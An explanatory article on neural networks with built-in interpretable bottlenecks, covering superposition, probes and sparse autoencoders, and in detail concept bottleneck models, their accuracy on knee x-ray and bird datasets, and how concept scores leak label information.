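# Neural networks with built-in interpretable bottlenecks: concept bottlenecks, codebooks, Backpacks and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

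## What does it mean to build an interpretable bottleneck into a network?

An interpretable bottleneck is a part of a neural network, built in before or during training, that the computation must pass through in a form people can inspect. For example, a network that identifies birds might have to score each photograph for features such as "black wing" and "hooked beak", then name the species from those scores alone. Someone who doubts the answer can read the scores, change one, and see whether the predicted species changes. Concept bottlenecks, codebooks, Backpacks and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks all attempt something like this, but they constrain quite different things.

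An ordinary network has no interpretable bottleneck. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each sum belongs to a neuron, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Activations in the layers between input and output are called hidden activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but the usual procedure does nothing to make the hidden activations meaningful to a person.

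### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious approach is to look at one neuron at a time and ask what makes it respond, and sometimes this works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect curves and little else. Neurons this clean seem to be rare in large language models, where a single neuron may fire for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens (an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

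The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a small example with three features and two neurons. The features are the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Two neurons cannot give each colour a neuron of its own, but they can give each colour a direction in the plane:

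- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

These arrows point 120 degrees apart. The network stores a mix of colours by multiplying each colour's arrow by the amount of that colour and adding the results. With amounts r, g and b, the first neuron's activation is r − g/2 − b/2. This activation depends on all three amounts, so on its own it isn't enough to determine any one of them.

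A later layer can still get the colours back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with each arrow (multiply the matching coordinates, then add) and applying ReLU. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Full red plus full green gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the layer recovers the right two colours at half strength. However, if red is at full strength, this readout misses any green of half strength or less. If at most two colours ever occur together, each point stands for exactly one mixture. If mixtures can contain all three colours, two different mixtures can land on the same point. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), and no later layer can tell them apart.

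So the trick is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In another experiment, with ten features and five neurons, the three most important features each got their own neuron over a range of sparsity, while the next three shared the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. A layer can therefore contain both neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several.

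Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when features are either on or off, a ReLU readout recovers almost every random pattern of active features. The proof assumes that the arrows are spread evenly enough and that the expected number of active features is at most of the order of d/log n, where d is the number of neurons and n the number of features. For the most evenly spread arrangements, they guarantee recovery of every pattern only up to the order of √d active features. Language seems well suited to this kind of packing because some of its features are very rare. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have some knowledge of people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million.

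None of this proves that superposition is what makes neurons in large models unreadable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whatever the cause, neurons don't correspond one-to-one with meanings.

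### Inspecting afterwards, or designing for inspection

Post-hoc interpretability takes an ordinary network after training and tries to work out what its activations contain. Two of its tools come up constantly.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information in an easily accessible form. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the network may ignore a property entirely even when a probe predicts it perfectly.

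A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of a finished one. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z with few nonzero entries, and its decoder D rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. Standard training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, with λ setting its strength. If the original network stores features as directions, with few active at a time, the entries of z may match those features, which people can then try to name. But the reconstruction is only approximate, and Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that training from different random starting points produces different sets of features.

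The alternative is to constrain the network itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses causal necessity as the criterion for an intrinsic method, meaning that its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so changing them directly changes the output. The bird classifier meets this criterion because it predicts only from its concept scores, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be removed without changing how the original model runs.

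Every neuron in an ordinary network also lies on the path from input to output, so the definition depends mostly on the word "interpretable". An architecture diagram cannot show whether a bottleneck is interpretable.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from language models, nearly all of which are now transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table maps each token to a learned vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to.

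A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can see (in most language models, the current one and those before it) and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update is

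h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The final stream is therefore the original embedding plus everything that every layer has added. A bottleneck that constrains only what one block writes doesn't restrict the information already in the stream. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would change their values but not the model's output. Inside the MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is at least some reason to examine neurons individually.

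After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a learned output vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Perplexity measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. For a text of N tokens, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average over the text, and exponentiate:

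perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ).

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 candidates would have a perplexity of 20, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Two perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text split into the same tokens.

### What each of the four designs constrains

A concept bottleneck limits which quantities reach the output. Designers choose a list of properties that people can name, train one unit to predict each, and give the final predictor only those units as input. The bird classifier above works this way.

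Codebooks make activations discrete by replacing the activation vector at chosen points in the network with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed learned set. A person can then look up which codes were active on a given input and which other inputs activate the same codes.

A Backpack is a language model that limits its output to a weighted sum of sense vectors. Each word has several sense vectors, which are the same in every context. The context determines only the weights in the sum, called contextualization weights.

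In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection applies a learned one-dimensional function, called an edge function, instead of multiplying by a single weight as in an ordinary network. The nodes add the results. Anyone can plot the edge functions as curves. The word "bottleneck" fits this design only loosely, because the design restricts the form of each step but not which information flows through the network or how much.

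Barez and colleagues distinguish concept bottlenecks, which impose a semantic constraint, from designs that impose a structural one. Only concept bottlenecks have labels before training. With codes and sense vectors, the designer guarantees discrete or fixed objects to inspect, but someone still has to work out afterwards what they mean. This is post-hoc interpretation, applied to parts that should be easier to interpret than neurons.

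### Four questions to ask of any design

"Interpretable" can mean several things, and a design may deliver one without the others. Four questions help to separate them.

1. Can a person say what the part represents?
2. Does the part carry only that?
3. Does changing it have the predicted effect?
4. Does any computation go around it, or remain opaque?

We can see a part of a network without knowing what it represents. An edge function deep inside a Kolmogorov-Arnold network may be a smooth curve, but its input is a mixture of everything in the layer below and has no name. A code in a codebook may fire on a hundred passages that look alike to one reader but not to another.

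An accurately labelled part can also encode information that its label doesn't mention. This is called leakage, and superposition suggests why to expect it, since a real-valued score has room for more than one fact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Someone who relies on the label may change the unit, see the output move exactly as calculated, and still be wrong about what the unit contains.

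An intervention tests an explanation only if the explanation predicts the effect beforehand, since almost any internal change alters the output somehow. Madsen and colleagues require the predicted and observed changes in the logits to differ by no more than a stated tolerance. They also require the intervention to use values like those that occurred in training. If a concept score always lay between 0 and 1 during training, setting it to 50 shows how the network extrapolates, but little about how it normally works.

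The most obvious way for computation to escape inspection is through a side channel, a path from input to output that skips the interpretable part. Designers often add one on purpose to recover accuracy. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrids as intrinsic, with some loss of fidelity. A design can make this loss measurable by splitting each logit into a contribution from every concept plus a remainder, and reporting the remainder. Even without a side channel, much of the computation is hard to inspect, because the layers that turn pixels into a score for "black wing" are an ordinary network, and so is the part of a Backpack that computes its contextualization weights.

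These questions overlap heavily with five conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for what they call inherent interpretability. Their company, Guide Labs, built the language model Steerling-8B to meet those conditions, so the model's results on them come from its own developer.

### Cost, and what a comparison has to hold equal

A design could answer all four questions well and still perform too poorly or need too many resources to be practical. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, reports that models with built-in interpretability typically underperform ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Such a result means little unless we know whether the experimenters matched the models on number of parameters (the weights and other values set by training), amount of computation, or training data.

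Parameter count, amount of arithmetic and running time do not rise and fall together. A network that reuses the same weights in several places has fewer parameters but does no less arithmetic, as *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out, and the number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to running time. Sparse models have enormous parameter counts but need only modest computation per input. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that two models can swap places in a ranking when the measure of efficiency changes, so researchers can, knowingly or not, report the measure that makes their design look best. Comparisons with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks can easily go wrong because each edge function has several coefficients where an ordinary connection has one weight, which gives these networks several times as many parameters as ordinary networks with the same wiring diagram.

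How much performance a network loses without superposition also depends on whether the number of neurons or the amount of computation is held fixed. With the number of neurons fixed, the network has to drop features, and Elhage and colleagues expect the loss to be large. They are much less sure of this with computation fixed, because a network could in principle have many more neurons and run only the few that an input needs.

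Steerling-8B's developers report average benchmark results within roughly 10% of those of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That gap mixes the effect of the concept module with the effect of less training. The developers also trained smaller models with and without the module across a wide range of compute budgets. These paired runs isolate the module's effect, which was a small penalty that did not grow with scale.

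## How does a concept bottleneck model work, and how accurate is it?

The idea of predicting a label only from scores for named concepts is older than the term "concept bottleneck". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, used something close to it to judge whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as "mustache", "wearing hat" and "round face". A final classifier then compared the two photographs' attribute scores, along with six measures of pose and image quality. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, this method was right for 83.62% of pairs, more than any earlier method. Adding scores for how closely parts of a face resembled those of 60 reference people raised accuracy to 85.29%. People who saw only tightly cropped faces were right for 97.53% of pairs.

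In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training photographs. The dataset has over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, plus a table of how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each animal. A system that has learned to recognise stripes and hooves on other animals could in principle identify a zebra using the zebra's row in the table.

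Networks trained end to end from pixels to labels soon overtook these models. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% on the same face benchmark. Its network was trained on four million labelled faces, so the lack of attributes was not the only difference, but results like this gave concept-based models a reputation for inaccuracy.

### From a photograph to a species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks and gave it its current name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models, nearly all published after the 2020 paper.

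A concept bottleneck model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns an input x into k concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a prediction ŷ. To build g, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have k units, and train each unit to predict one concept. Their bird model builds g from Inception-v3, an image classifier, and uses a single linear layer for f.

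Here is a miniature version with three concepts, three species and invented numbers. A photograph goes through g, which gives scores of 2.0 for "black wing", −0.5 for "hooked beak" and 1.5 for "white belly". These raw scores are logits, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts them to probabilities of 88%, 38% and 82%. The final layer multiplies each raw score by a learned weight for each species and adds the results:

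| | Black wing | Hooked beak | White belly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Weights for swallow | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Weights for shrike | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Weights for crow | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 |

For swallow, the sum is 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 4.5. Softmax turns the three totals into probabilities of about 84% for swallow, 11% for shrike and 4% for crow. Swallow and shrike have the same weights for wing and belly, so the beak score alone decides between them. If a birder sees that the beak is hooked and changes its score to 1.5, swallow's total drops to 0.5, shrike's rises to 6.5, and shrike's probability rises above 99%.

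The real bird model has 112 concepts and 200 species, which makes 22,400 weights. A person can still break any prediction into 112 contributions, but it takes longer. Because g is an ordinary image network, the model doesn't show why "hooked beak" got −0.5.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example needs an input xᵢ, a label yᵢ and a value cᵢⱼ for every concept j. People must supply the concept values for training, but the model needs only the input afterwards. Let L_Y measure the error on the label and L_C the error on one concept. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes:

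- **Independent.** Train g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ). Separately, train f on the true concepts to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
- **Sequential.** Train g in the same way, then freeze it and train f on its predictions, minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
- **Joint.** Train both together to minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The independent scheme keeps the label predictor f closest to what the concepts mean to people, because f is trained only on true concept values. The drawback, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out, is that f has to work with predicted concepts when the model is used. Suppose g often misses hooked beaks when a bird faces the camera. A sequential f can learn to put less weight on the beak score because it is trained on g's predictions, but an independent f can't.

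In joint training, the label loss also passes back through f to g and changes the concept scores, and λ sets how strongly training keeps those scores close to the concept labels. The model approaches a standard network trained without concept labels as λ goes to zero, and the sequential model as λ grows very large. At intermediate values, a score can drift away from its concept if that helps predict the label.

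### Knee x-rays: better than a standard network

The first of Koh and colleagues' two experiments used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The model predicted the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone at particular places in the knee. Here f was a small three-layer network, so a person can't directly read even the step from concepts to grade.

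The table gives the test results for both experiments. RMSE (root mean square error) is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true values.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
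| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential bottlenecks beat the standard network by more than the variation between training runs. But the standard network was trained without the concept labels. The multitask model has no bottleneck either, but it is trained to make its last layer predictive of the concepts as well as the label. Its error is 0.425, which is about two-thirds of the bottlenecks' improvement over the standard network. So most of the gain probably comes from the extra labels, and the bottleneck itself does not reduce accuracy on this task.

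With concept labels, the sequential model also needed fewer x-rays, doing about as well with a quarter of the data as the standard model did with all of it. But each x-ray needed eleven labels (ten concepts and a grade) instead of one. This trade-off can be worthwhile in medicine, because getting more x-rays requires more patients, while a radiologist is already examining the existing x-rays and could add the extra labels.

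To see when a bottleneck should help, Koh and colleagues analysed a linear version of the problem with d inputs and k concepts. The label depends on the input only through the concepts, and random noise with variance σ_C² affects each concept and σ_Y² the label. Each model has some excess error beyond that of the best possible predictor. As the amount of training data grows, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is at most

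( (k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² ).

With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, σ_C² = 1 and σ_Y² = 9, this is (0.9 + 1)/10 = 0.19. The bottleneck does better because it uses the noisy label only to fit 10 weights and learns the rest from the less noisy concepts.

The analysis assumes that once the concepts are known, the input contains no further information about the label. Concept bottlenecks in general rely on this assumption, according to Knab and colleagues. Knee grading comes unusually close to meeting it because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade.

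The data processing also helped. For most of the concepts, radiologists had assessed only participants who reached the standard x-ray threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else. The concepts therefore couldn't distinguish most cases in the two lowest grades of the original five-level scale, so Koh and colleagues merged those grades. Merging them was reasonable, but it removed a distinction that a bottleneck model would have struggled to make.

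### Birds: a real gap

The bird experiment used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues describe the bottlenecks' accuracy as "comparable" to that of standard models across both tasks, which is generous for birds. The joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard model, well outside the variation between runs, and the other two bottlenecks were 6.5 to 6.8 points less accurate. The joint model was also 3.7 points less accurate than the multitask model, which had the same concept labels. It had a slight advantage only when training data were scarce.

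The joint model's better score also depends on how much freedom it had to alter its concepts. For birds, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01, which gave the best species accuracy among settings that kept concept accuracy high. Because λ applies to each of 112 concept losses, their combined weight by the printed formula is about 1.12, against 1 for the species loss. For knees, λ was 1 with ten concepts, a combined weight of 10. The two experiments use different loss functions, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the species loss had plenty of influence over the bird model's concept scores. Getting scores trained only to match their concept labels requires the independent or sequential model, and accuracy on birds then falls by closer to 7 points than 2.

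The joint model's accuracy depends partly on passing raw scores, which can take any value, to the final layer. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the scores into this range makes training harder. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar drop in accuracy with a different image network, VGG-16. Joint training reached 78.8% species accuracy with raw scores and 75.4% with probabilities, while the independent model reached 77.5%. With raw scores, the joint model therefore beat the independent model by only about 1 point, compared with about 4 points in the original experiment.

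### Could a probe have found the same concepts?

If a standard network already contains the concepts, there is less reason to build them in. Koh and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to predict each concept from the standard models' activations. On knees, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottlenecks. On birds, the probes got 9.3% of concept values wrong, against 3.1–3.4% for the bottlenecks. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model can get a low error rate by predicting that most attributes are absent. The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of predicted attributes that are present with the share of present attributes that the model finds. It was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottlenecks.

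This is decent evidence that training on concepts makes them easier to extract, but weaker evidence that the standard bird network lacked the information. The probes on that network were linear and used only its fully connected layer, and a peculiarity in the concept labels would have allowed a very different method to succeed.

### One list of attributes per species

In the original bird data, one non-expert crowdworker per photograph marked 312 attributes. The marks were noisy, since one person might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had "black wing" marked, they applied that label to every crow photograph. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

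As a result, all birds of a species share the same concept labels. Males and females get the same plumage labels, and a bird whose feet are behind a branch still gets its species' leg colour. The labels now describe the species rather than the photograph, so they all fit in a table with one row for each of the 200 species and one column for each of the 112 concepts.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the rows are all different, so the list also determines the species. It works as a code for the label, though a much longer one than necessary, since eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) deliberately used attributes this way in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification*, representing each class by a vector of its attributes.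 In a concept bottleneck, however, the scores are supposed to describe what is in the image.

A little probability shows the problem. Let t_j(y) be 1 if the table gives attribute j to species y, and 0 otherwise. For a photograph x, the best possible estimate of the concept label is

P(cⱼ = 1 | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · t_j(y),

which is the total probability of all the species that have the attribute. Suppose a photograph leaves a 70% chance of a swallow and a 30% chance of a shrike, and only the shrike's row includes "hooked beak". The ideal score for "hooked beak" is then 30%, even if the beak is out of the frame. A network can learn to produce such scores by recognising species and never looking at beaks.

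It wouldn't need to be very good at recognising species, either. The standard model names the right species 82.5% of the time, and looking up that species' row would then give all 112 concepts correctly. Suppose that when it is wrong, the row it picks differs from the right one in a fifth of the concepts. The average concept error would be 17.5% × 0.2 = 3.5%, about the same as the bottlenecks' 3.4%. The one-fifth is an invented figure, but the calculation shows how a low concept error can arise without any separate recognition of wings or beaks. The link between species and concepts may also explain why joint training gave the lowest concept error on birds, where getting better at species automatically means getting better at the concept labels, and the highest on knees, where two x-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels.

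Saralajew and colleagues compared the species lists with the crowdworkers' original marks and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the marks the workers were most certain about raised agreement to 84%. A model that reproduced the workers' marks exactly would therefore score about 82% on the usual measure of concept accuracy. Some of the disagreement comes from the workers' errors, so a model that correctly identified every visible attribute might score somewhat higher. But the 97% that bottlenecks reach is hard to explain unless they predict which attributes are typical of the species.

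Species accuracy also depends on the species lists. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' true marks for each photograph, and the best got 37.5% right. They also trained joint bottlenecks on each kind of label, using a smaller image network than the original. Species accuracy was 72.6% with the species lists and 58.2% with the marks for individual photographs. Leakage could account for some of the 20.7-point gap between 58.2% and 37.5%, but 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because a concept score can express degrees of evidence that one worker's yes or no leaves out.

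### When the background changes

A network that identifies birds by their surroundings will fail when the surroundings change. Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck protects against this by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test images, they shuffled which background went with which species, so robins might all appear on grass.

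The standard model's error on this test was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues argue that the bottlenecks do better because many species share each attribute, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training and no single background predicts it well. This benefit doesn't require labels for each photograph, because even the species lists force the network to group birds that appear against different backgrounds.

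The protection is only partial, though, because the model still misidentified nearly half the birds. Average concept error was about 7%, or roughly eight wrong attributes per photograph. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. They also report no multitask result for it, so some of the bottleneck's apparent benefit may again come from the extra labels.

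## Do the concept scores carry only what their labels say?

A concept score can be accurate and still carry information beyond its label. Suppose that swallows and crows both have black wings, so knowing that a bird has black wings doesn't help identify which of the two it is. If a model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.7 for every swallow and 0.9 for every crow, both values round to "yes" and the model's concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can separate the two species perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

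*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ add about the label y for someone who already knows the hard concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the example, H(y | c) is 1 bit because two equally likely species remain, and H(y | ĉ, c) is 0, so the score leaks 1 bit.

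In joint training, leaking like this can lower the total loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that is certain both species have black wings has a concept loss of 0 but a label loss of log 2, or about 0.69, because the label predictor has to guess. If the model instead gives one species a score of 0.7 and the other 0.9, the average concept loss is 0.23, but the label loss can fall almost to zero. With λ = 1, the total drops from 0.69 to roughly 0.23. Raising λ increases the penalty for leakage, but leakage can still lower the total loss. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 separate the species just as well at a concept loss of only 0.015, provided the label predictor puts a large enough weight on the difference.

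Sequential training removes this incentive because the concept predictor never receives the species labels. The scores can still differ between species by accident. For example, a blue sheen on swallows might slightly lower the detector's score for "black", and a label predictor trained on these scores will learn to use the difference. Only independent training prevents the label predictor from learning that a score of 0.7 means swallow.

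### One concept doing the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by retraining Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. If a unit carries only information about its concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle.

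The joint model did far better than the oracle across the ten single-concept tests, with errors (RMSE) of 0.44 to 0.50 against 0.59 to 0.80. For one concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, nearly as good as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. So a unit meant to report one feature of the knee carried most of the network's information about the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential model as performing similarly to the oracle, which is roughly right. But its error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, and the standard deviation between runs was under 0.01. This also looks like a small leak.

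Their other test used attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a given score. In the bird models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three mapping methods. This happened in both the independent and joint models, so joint training can't be the whole explanation. The species-level labels are a more likely cause, since a "leg color" detector can predict them correctly by recognising the species from any feature.

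The maps are weaker evidence than the single-concept test because Margeloiu and colleagues show example images instead of measuring how often the maps miss. They also suspect that existing mapping methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

### Irrelevant concepts that predict the label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can let a lot of information leak through the concept scores. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a model that used only their true values would be right 50% of the time. The sequential bottleneck was right 69% of the time.

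This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and two digits that are both clearly not 4s can lie at different distances from that boundary. Here the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Even concepts defined by random cuts through the space of images leaked information in this way, and using more of these concepts leaked more information.

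This makes the final layer harder to interpret. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose score for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. We can't conclude from this that tremors are a strong sign of the disease, because the score could be predictive due to other information it contains.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts. On the odd-or-even task, this surplus is 19 percentage points. A surplus is good evidence of leakage, but the lack of one doesn't rule leakage out, because errors in predicting the concepts can cancel the gain. With all ten knee concepts, the oracle's error was 0.16 and the joint model's was 0.42, so there was no surplus, even though the same training method leaks heavily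 in the single-concept tests.

The problem gets worse when the bottleneck lacks a concept the task needs. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had units only for "x is positive" and "y is positive". Half the time x and y have different signs, and then the answer depends entirely on z. A predictor using the true values of the two concepts had an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The joint bottleneck reached 0.999, because the units for x and y also carried information about z.

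Adding a third, unlabelled unit to learn about z didn't reliably stop leakage. The extra unit often failed to pick up z, and sometimes contained information about x and y. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

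### Rounding the scores

Hard concept models round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. This removes the leak in the swallow example, where both scores become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared soft and hard concepts on synthetic data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts gave about 50%, as expected.

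Hard concepts can still leak when there are many of them. Each yes-or-no answer divides the images into two groups, so an image's combined answers narrow down what kind of image it is, even if the individual questions are irrelevant. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes this leakage as weaker than leakage from soft concepts.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. If a photograph could equally well show a swallow or a shrike, the plausible sets of concepts are the swallow's and the shrike's, but rounding each concept separately can produce a mixture that fits neither bird. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to an insufficient list of concepts and to a concept predictor that is not expressive enough to represent dependencies between concepts. They address the first cause with a side channel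 that carries what the concepts leave out, and the second with an autoregressive model, which predicts each concept using the ones before it.

Concept embedding models, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2022, go in the opposite direction and give each concept more room. For every concept, the network computes one vector v⁺ for "present" and another v⁻ for "absent", then mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

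p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

The label predictor receives this whole vector, which might have 16 entries, instead of a single score. The network computes both vectors from the image, so they can differ between two birds even when the model is certain that each has black wings. Using a vector can recover accuracy that a single score loses, but nothing limits the extra information to the concept.

### Predicting a concept is not encoding only that concept

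Concept training optimizes each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective, as long as the concept can be recovered from it.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for everything else. Write zⱼ for the representation of concept cⱼ, and x for the image. The quantity to minimise is

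I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ),

the information that zⱼ still gives about the image once the value of the concept is known. It is zero if all images with the same concept value produce the same distribution of representations. In practice, training minimises

label loss + β · concept loss + γ Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ),

where β and γ are weights and D_KL measures how far the distribution of zⱼ for this image is from one that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the third term amounts to the squared distance between the raw score and a fixed target, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to raw scores of about 0.85 and 2.2. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which closes the gap between swallow and crow. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small difference that remains.

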